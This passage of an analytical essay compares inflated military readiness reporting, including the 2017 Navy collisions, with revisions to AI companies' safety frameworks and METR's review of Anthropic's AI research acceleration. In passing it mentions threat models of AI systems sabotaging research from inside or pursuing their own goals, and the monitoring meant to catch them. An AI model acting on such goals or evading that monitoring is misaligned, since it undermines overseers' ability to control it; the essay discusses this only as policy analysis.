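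People who receive inflated reports learn to discount them. Pentagon staff officers told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and one admitted sending in bad data in an earlier job. This discounting hurts honest commanders. If readers subtract ten points from every figure, they take a truthful 85% to mean 75%, and a commander who wants them to believe 85% has to report 95%.

### The Navy's collisions in 2017

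Four US warships had serious accidents in the western Pacific in 2017. The cruiser *Antietam* ran aground in Tokyo Bay in January, and the cruiser *Lake Champlain* collided with a fishing boat in May. The destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships in June and August, killing 17 American sailors. Investigations found that the Navy had come to accept shortfalls that its own reporting system had recorded.

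A ship earns a separate certification for each mission area, such as seamanship, navigation or surface warfare, by completing a series of exercises. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), when a ship based in Japan could not renew a certification in time, its crew wrote a risk assessment mitigation plan. The plan had to state why the certification had lapsed, what risks this created, what the crew would do about them, and when the ship would recertify. Headquarters then decided how to use the ship. The Navy expected such lapses to be rare.

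Expired certifications became normal within about two years. According to the Navy's review, the share of certifications that its ships in Japan had completed fell from 93% to 62%, so the share missing rose from 7% to 38%. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), testimony for GAO, reports similar figures for expired certifications among the cruisers and destroyers based there.

| Date | Certifications missing or expired | Source |
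|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7% | U.S. Navy |
| January 2015 | 7% | Pendleton |
| 2016 | 38% | U.S. Navy |
| June 2017 | 37% | Pendleton |

GAO found that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare (CNN, 2017). By June 2017, more than two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date.

The main cause was a lack of time. According to Pendleton, the planned schedule for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States set aside 26% of their time for training. The schedule for ships in Japan set aside none, so crews had to "train on the margins" of other work. Demand was also rising. The Navy's review found that the average cruiser or destroyer in its Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, spent 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. GAO recommended a sustainable schedule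 in May 2015 and the Defense Department agreed, but in August 2017 the Navy was still reviewing the new schedule for these ships.

Nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one expired certification, and each had a mitigation plan. Almost all the plans listed a lack of training time as the cause and a new training date as the remedy, which did nothing to make the ship safer in the meantime. The review concluded that the process had become an "administrative acknowledgement" of the lapse, without a real evaluation of the risk. A plan that followed the procedure could therefore still give headquarters false confidence.

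This was easier to accept because the ships kept completing their missions, which gave headquarters little reason to doubt its earlier decisions. Defense Daily reported that a separate inquiry, the Strategic Readiness Review, used the term "normalization-of-deviation" for the way people come to accept lower and lower standards as normal. In testimony to the House, the U.S. Navy (2018) accepted that inquiry's finding that leaders had relaxed safety standards to meet operational and budget demands.

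Even valid certifications overstated what crews could do. All four ships in the accidents held a current navigation certification, but the certification exercises relied heavily on checklists. They did not test whether the crew could keep track of other ships or how well the bridge worked with the combat information center, where sailors follow nearby vessels on radar. When assessors examined the *Fitzgerald* in February 2017, four months before its collision, they noted poor communication from the bridge in most of the individual exercises, but their summary did not mention the pattern.

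Surface warfare exercises require more of that teamwork, so they might have exposed the weakness. But all four ships' surface warfare certifications had expired between nine and 17 months earlier.

Three of the sailors on the *McCain*'s bridge were on loan from the *Antietam*. The ship's watch list showed them as qualified, but two had received their qualifications on the day they arrived, without a new test on the *McCain*'s equipment. On the morning of the collision, the bridge crew accidentally moved control of the steering to another console and believed the steering had failed, although it still worked. Control then passed between stations four times in the last two minutes before the collision.

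The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) cites GAO figures showing that the *Fitzgerald* lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the *McCain* lacked six of ten. The Navy objected that GAO had left out 12 lower-level qualifications. If navigation was one of those 12, the GAO figures are consistent with the Navy's finding that both ships were certified in it.

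Expired certifications do not fully explain the accidents. The *Lake Champlain* was not based in Japan, and other ships with expired certifications had no collisions. In its review, the Navy blamed the accidents directly on poor seamanship and failures to follow safe navigation practices. The expired certifications matter here because they show that headquarters had a warning and accepted paperwork in response.

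The Navy canceled all the mitigation plans in October 2017. According to the U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019), any operation outside the surface force's rules now requires notifying a four-star fleet commander. This makes exceptions more visible to a senior officer, but that officer also has missions to carry out.

### Honest reports and low ratings

In the Navy case, commanders did report many of their problems. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Readiness of Arleigh Burke-Class Destroyers* (2020) examined 12 destroyers, using records from 2013 to 2018. The commanding officers of nine of them had reported training deficiencies in the Navy's version of DRRS, such as being unable to certify in a mission area. The auditors found that the Navy had not addressed the deficiencies it identified. More honest ratings would not have helped much if nobody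 acted on them.

Some Army officers denied that ratings were inflated. One respondent in 1999 wrote that officers were telling the truth and that their performance evaluations did not depend on C-ratings. A retired four-star general told Tillson and colleagues that he had commanded a battalion, two brigades, a division and a major Army command without ever being pressed to report a particular rating, and he did not think he had pressed anyone else. His career covers far more reports than most, but he may not be the best judge of whether his subordinates felt pressure. Officers who reach four stars may also have faced less pressure than those whose careers stalled.

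Marquand notes that wanting a bigger budget can also push ratings down. The U.S. Army's reporting regulation tells commanders to "neither mask nor exaggerate" deficiencies, which suggests that the Army expects errors in both directions. A battalion commander hoping for promotion and a service chief preparing a budget may want different ratings for the same unit.

The best-known low ratings came in November 1999, when two Army divisions, the 10th Mountain and the mechanized 1st Infantry, reported C-4, the worst grade for a unit in service. George W. Bush told the 2000 Republican convention that two divisions would have to report "not ready for duty". The Army had produced these embarrassing ratings itself, which is hard to reconcile with a system that always conceals bad news.

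Marquand argues that critics misread these ratings. Parts of both divisions were on operations in the Balkans, while their C-ratings measured readiness for a major war. A tank unit in Bosnia cannot train for large battles as it would at home, so its training rating falls even if it is doing its current job well. It may also be gaining experience and cohesion that the formula does not count. On this reading, the divisions reported accurately, but the public took a rating for one mission as a rating for all of them. Nothing in his account suggests that the divisions rated themselves low to get more money.

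### How strong is the case for a general bias?

None of these studies measured whether, or by how much, commanders overrated their units on average. The 1976 and 1999 surveys measured what people believed or had experienced, GAO compared official ratings with concerns from the field, and Wong and Gerras collected stories. Measuring the bias would require taking a random sample of units and comparing each unit's own rating with an independent test of the same abilities at about the same time. The average difference would show the direction and size of the error.

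It is well established that officers faced pressure to raise ratings and that many distrusted the reports. Army unit ratings were probably too high on average in the mid-1970s, since commanders described both a motive for raising them and a legal way to do it. The case for a similar bias in every service and period is much weaker. The Navy evidence is mainly about leaders who tolerated problems that ships had already reported, and budget requests can push ratings down.

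Lowering every rating by the same amount would not correct the bias, because some commanders reported honestly and others did not, and a reader cannot tell from a report whether it is honest. Tillson and colleagues took the main point of the 1999 findings to be that a limited number of inaccurate reports is enough to cast doubt on all the rest.

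## Have AI companies' thresholds and safeguard levels drifted?

AI companies have revised their safety frameworks often enough that the frameworks can be checked for the first fault in military readiness reporting, where a grade keeps its name but its meaning changes. Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023.

A revision loosens a framework if it gives the company fewer duties or makes the same duties apply later, and tightens it if it does the opposite. Raising a capability threshold therefore loosens the framework, because a model must become more dangerous before stronger safeguards apply. Other revisions only clarify the wording, or change which risks and attackers the framework covers.

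### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, to match models with safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 a more dangerous generation. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would need. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. A participant in an early forum discussion, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, called the policy an "IOU on the most important questions", though probably an acceptable one.

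Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers all nine versions, explains that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

This reason has some merit, since a model can be far more dangerous in one field than in another. Version 2.1 also filled part of the gap by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons program and splitting the AI research threshold in two. But the ASL-4 safeguards remained vague, and on May 22, seven weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Under the old rule, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due by then.

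Anthropic reports its revisions in two places, and its accounts of this one differ. The changelog inside the policy records the withdrawal. The summary on Anthropic's website describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new duty to reconsider thresholds, but not the old duty it replaced. Someone who read only the website would have thought the policy had become slightly stricter, when it had in fact been loosened.

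In February 2026 Anthropic stopped trying to define future levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. It still uses the name "ASL-3" for protections already in place.

### Requirements that Anthropic missed and then relaxed

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed its compliance with version 1.0. It admitted finishing its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Version 1.0 had also required tests to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.) Anthropic had not designed its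 tests in one field to establish that safety margin, and version 2.0 replaced the requirement with informal estimates.

Anthropic had plausible reasons for both changes. The three-month cycle had pushed staff to test often rather than well, and nobody knew how to predict the margin with confidence. A three-day delay also mattered little. Still, when an organization misses a requirement and then relaxes it, the change alone doesn't show whether the rule was bad or the organization wanted to stop failing it. The relaxed Afghan standards raised the same problem.

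In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter in one respect, because passing a fixed list of tests is no longer enough if the list misses a danger. But outsiders can check a score against a set number more easily than they can judge whether a case is persuasive.

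Another revision clearly loosened the policy. Under version 1.0, a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. From version 2.0, signs of such autonomy only prompted more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of autonomy it first chose did not justify ASL-3.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the new version had weakened the policy. In the comments on a forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one reader judged that the AI research threshold had risen a lot and the deployment standard had weakened, but the security standard had not. Another thought the new security standard was more specific about which attackers the company had to stop.

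The post's author also withdrew an accusation that Anthropic had once reported an ASL-3 threshold as a mere warning line. The dispute was over the meaning of version 1.0, which set the threshold at more than 50% success on "the tasks". This could mean either five sample tasks in an appendix or a whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When an old rule is this unclear, it is hard to prove that a later one is looser.

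### Who could steal an ASL-3 model?

The ASL-3 Security Standard describes which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At first the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exclusion in version 2.2 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

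Before the change, the standard covered all insiders except those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Afterward, it also left out insiders who met only one of those conditions. As a result, Anthropic was no longer committed to guarding against an expert employee who wanted to sell a model.

Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not require this protection. Its main concern in biology was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's restrictions) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them from the standard would not change the risk much. In AI research, the concern was that an AI system would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

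The biology argument depends on what a thief would do with the model. If one employee stole and published it, many people would have a copy without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that this is less likely than a jailbreak, but the security standard exists to deal with theft.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed that even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the model weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the aim was lower. He thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its limits on how much data can leave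 its systems, one of the main measures it built for ASL-3.

Version 2.2 was a clarification for staff who had always assumed the lower standard, but for the others it removed a requirement that Anthropic probably could not have met in time. The earlier wording fits the stricter reading better, because it made a narrow exception and still covered other insiders. The change therefore loosened the requirement, although Anthropic called it a "minor revision". Assessing the company's security in May 2025 against both wordings would show whether it failed the old standard but passed the new one.

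### Rewording the AI research threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research more often than any other.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, or fitting two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two conditions, now separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
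| 3.0, February 2026 | Only two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without significant AI help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI help |

Version 2.0 put a number on two years of progress in one. Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give

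4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35,

so effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth is 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that this is harder to reach than "doubling" may suggest, because AI researchers can find better methods but cannot immediately build more data centers. If compute keeps growing at 4.2 times a year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of about 290, compared with 8.4 in a normal year. On the logarithmic scale that the calculation uses, research would have to advance about 2.7 times as fast as before, not twice as fast.

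Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research, two weeks after Anthropic had warned that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed it. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue their own goals. Version 3.0 partly replaced this threshold with one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, which can apply before research is automated. For systems that reach the new threshold, however, Anthropic planned only to describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its risk reports.

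Two later revisions changed the baseline for the doubling. Let *r* be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *n* the rate it would expect today without much help from AI, and *h* the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI helped much. The conditions on speed are:

- Version 3.1: *r* ≥ 2*n*
- Version 3.4: *r* ≥ 2 × max(*n*, *h*)

Suppose researchers once made 10 units of progress a year without AI. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so they would now make only 4 units alone, but with AI they make 9. This meets the speed condition under version 3.1, because 9 is more than twice 4. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20, twice the original 10. Because the July wording uses the larger of the two rates without AI, it could make the speed condition harder to meet but never easier. Anthropic also tightened a second condition. Previously,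 it was enough that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but now that outcome must seem likely.

Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress might continue at a steady rate. This reasoning is coherent, but in the example above, AI is responsible for more than half of all progress and the company is still below its threshold.

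The July revision loosened the threshold, but it partly reversed a change made in April. Version 3.0 also compared progress with a historical rate, so if that rate was 10, it would have required 20 as well. In this example, the April revision lowered the requirement and the July revision raised it again. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and changes in both directions fit that explanation better than a steady effort to avoid crossing the threshold.

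The company's descriptions were less consistent. On its website, Anthropic wrote that neither of the April updates significantly changed the policy's substance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes them as "mostly clarificatory" but with "some substantive changes" to this threshold. Changing the baseline from past progress to expected progress without AI was certainly substantive.

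The harder condition did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing, made four months after the July revision, in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress.

In May 2026, version 3.3 changed another threshold, the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, this threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes it easier. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the threshold is now harder or easier to reach overall, because that depends on how many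 models would meet only the old description and how many would meet only the new one.

### What version 3.0 moved

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it believes the whole industry should do.

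| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping capable teams make new types | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; propose policies to governments | The same argument to a higher standard, covering well-resourced attackers |
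| AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage | Report on capabilities, behavior, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
| Dramatically faster AI research | Start ambitious security projects, keep central records, test models' behavior, publish risk reports | Protection against top-tier states and malicious insiders, and evidence that models lack dangerous goals |

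Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, that protection against theft by state-level attackers (Security Level 4 on a scale developed by the research institute RAND) now appears only among the recommendations. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. A year earlier, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its own ASL-3 standard. The two positions do not contradict each other, because the recommendation concerns more dangerous models, but only the ASL-3 standard was ever binding on Anthropic.

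According to Williams and Freund, the company also stopped implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the looser commitments concern future models.

In exchange, Anthropic took on duties to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic reported in early April that it had done so, though launching such projects is much easier than achieving the level of security they aim for.

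The change in what Anthropic must do when it reaches its AI research threshold matters more than the threshold's rewording. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached AI R&D-5. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, that threshold was still roughly the same as AI R&D-5, but the company's own plan no longer promised that protection. A reader who knew only the old policy would have expected much stronger safeguards than the new one required.

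### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. It also had more powerful models by the time such studies finished. It had adopted ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act.

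Ambiguity explains why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds. It is a weaker reason for reducing what the policy requires after a model crosses one. Anthropic justified that change by saying that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without cooperation from governments and competitors. It added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Quietly weakening those definitions would have been the kind of drift seen in some military ratings. Anthropic instead changed the policy's structure openly, so readers could at least see what had been removed.

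Karnofsky goes further, arguing that version 3.0 is not a regrettable concession because the old policy had begun to distort the company's work. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Staff could pursue measures that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline never came. The old policy also put pressure on the risk assessments. As Williams and Freund explain, a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so triggers a very burdensome duty.

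A commander who expects to be punished for a low rating has a reason to report a higher one. Reducing the penalty should make honest reports more likely, and Anthropic's announcement in November fits that prediction, although one case cannot confirm it. But a finding with few consequences also provides little protection. Navy destroyer crews reported their training deficiencies, and the Navy did not correct them.

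Other critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy's design. The forum post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

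The critics have the better evidence on this point. Anthropic used the words "public commitment", and few readers would expect such a commitment to last only until the company changed its mind. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is a reasonable way to judge changes to a plan, but a commitment is useful because it holds even when the people who made it later see good reasons to break it. Anthropic will find it harder to make another commitment that people believe.

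Karnofsky replies that a commitment helps only if the people who made it foresaw the future well enough to choose the right one. Otherwise it can force a company to spend effort on the wrong protections. He believes the old policy got Anthropic to build better defenses against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. But he worries that in security it drew attention to the theft of model weights and away from many small, dull improvements.

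Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive about it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a commitment it will not keep. They also value the risk reports and the roadmap. Still, they think dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear other companies will use the change as an excuse. They point out that Anthropic could have kept more firm promises in version 3.0 without giving up much, such as requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

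### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI has revised its thresholds less often. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the first version of OpenAI's framework to December 18, 2023, in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. That version tracked four kinds of risk and rated each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Version 2, published in April 2025, kept only the high and critical levels, and OpenAI may now release a model rated high once it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

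A high rating used to block release and no longer does, but most of this change is relabelling rather than loosening. The beta rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, while version 2 rates the model's capability and assesses the safeguards separately. Suppose a model knows a lot about dangerous biology but has filters that reliably prevent it from sharing that knowledge. Under the beta it could have had a high rating before safeguards and a medium one after them, and under version 2 it would be a High model with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI could release it under either version.

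Version 2 also narrowed the framework's scope by removing persuasion, one of the four tracked risks, which OpenAI chose to handle through other policies. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also announced the separate reports on safeguards, which tightened the process by requiring evidence about the protections as well as the model.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as "the foundation" of its approach, may define catastrophic risk differently. Two definitions in one company can cause the same confusion as the Joint Staff's two sets of C-level definitions did before 1999.

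OpenAI decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework in August, just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. That timing would ordinarily be suspicious, but OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also introduced new monitoring, which added about 20% to its computing costs.

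OpenAI's changes since then mostly concern safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* organized safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during use by staff, and protecting against misuse after release. These practices are stricter than those required by version 2, which ties safeguards during development to the Critical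 threshold. They do not redefine High or Critical, so any drift in those terms would have to come with the rewritten framework.

### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It published version 1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, version 2 in February 2025 and version 3 in September 2025. In version 1, one example of crossing the AI research threshold was tripling the pace of progress in algorithms. Version 2 described a substantial acceleration over historical rates without giving a figure. Removing the number made the threshold vaguer, but not clearly higher or lower. Anthropic instead kept a doubling as its standard and argued over the baseline.

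Version 3 mostly widened the framework's scope. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, so the two companies moved in opposite directions on a similar risk in the same year. Flynn and colleagues also announced that Google DeepMind, which had been carrying out safety reviews before public releases, would extend them to large internal uses of models with advanced AI research abilities. This tightened the framework, because a model can cause harm inside a company without being released.

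In April 2026, version 3.1 added tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones. More levels can give earlier warning, but they make a framework stricter only if reaching one requires the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't have to do.

### Drift or open revision?

Definitional drift occurs when a threshold or standard keeps its name but changes its meaning. Even if a company announces the change, it can still mislead people who know only the name. In an open revision, the company replaces or removes a rule and says so.

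| Change | Direction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing interval and safety margin, 2024 | Loosened | Open revision |
| Anthropic's promise to define the next level, 2025 | Loosened | Open in the changelog, missing from the website summary |
| ASL-3 security, 2025 | Loosened by narrowing the scope | Drift, announced as minor |
| Anthropic's company commitments, version 3.0 | Loosened for future models, with more reporting | Open revision |
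| Anthropic's AI research threshold, versions 3.1 and 3.4 | Moved in both directions | Drift, announced and partly explained |
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, version 3.3 | Moved in both directions | Drift, announced |
| OpenAI's release rule, version 2 | Mostly relabelled | Open revision |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, version 2 | Loosened by narrowing the scope | Open revision |
| Google DeepMind's AI research threshold, version 2 | Made vaguer | Drift |
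| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, version 3 | Tightened by widening the scope | Open revision |

The change to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is the clearest parallel with military readiness reporting. Anthropic kept the standard's name but narrowed its scope, which made compliance easier just before the company had to comply. The history of the AI research threshold more closely resembles the Army's long search for a workable training rating.

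These changes are much easier to find than most of the military ones. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a section on how the thresholds had changed since the previous report, so readers can check the definitions before comparing the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of goals the company has completed or changed. In October, for example, Anthropic archived a goal of building an internal method to find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants in its reward program, so readers can compare the February wording with the result the company reported.

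However, a company writes its own changelog and decides which changes to call minor. Anthropic described the withdrawn promise, the narrower ASL-3 standard and the April revision of its AI research threshold as minor, but each change was larger than that suggests. A changelog also records only changes in wording. Measuring their effect would require rating the same system under both the old and new wording, as it would for military units.

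## Do AI companies rate themselves optimistically?

An AI company can report that its model is further from a threshold than the evidence suggests, or that its safeguards are stronger than they are, without changing the threshold's wording. To catch either error, someone outside the company has to see the same evidence the company did. In 2026, someone outside Anthropic saw the evidence behind its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research.

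### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress is one of the two ways to cross the company's AI research threshold. The company rated the risk from automated research as low.

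Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had understated the size of the acceleration. Using figures from the private report, it calculated that one leading indicator, a measure that moves before finished models improve, implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed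 its threshold by July 15, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

The public wording was literally true, but 1.2 is also less than 2, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic was close to its threshold or far below it. The 1976 battalion commanders who used all the flexibility in their regulation also filed reports without false statements.

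Anthropic had some reason to stress that the true figure might be lower, since it suspected its estimate was too high. It had less reason to omit that the figure might be above 2. Secrecy does not convincingly explain the omission, because both the 1.97 and the private sentence became public in November, even though Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review.

### What METR found inside the company

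METR's other November document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more than the risk report. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

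METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders don't know what the check would have shown.

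Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them, are loose:

| Quantity | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval); 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
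| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantial |

The third row could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

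In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the public findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. The threshold's July wording makes this conclusion less certain, because it requires progress to be twice as fast as both the old pace and the pace today would be without significant help from AI.

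Suppose the earlier rate was 1 and was also the fastest sustained rate without AI. If the current rate is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the rate would be 1.2, and the threshold would be 2.4. More generally, with a current rate of *r*, the rate without AI is 1 + 0.2(*r* − 1), and the company crosses the threshold when

*r* ≥ 2 × [1 + 0.2(*r* − 1)], or *r* ≥ 2.67.

That is above METR's central estimate but within the range that would not have surprised it. If AI caused the whole increase, a rate of 2 would be enough. Two honest people could therefore accept METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. An unusually slow period before late 2025, which METR thought possible, would raise the required rate further.

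### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

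Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

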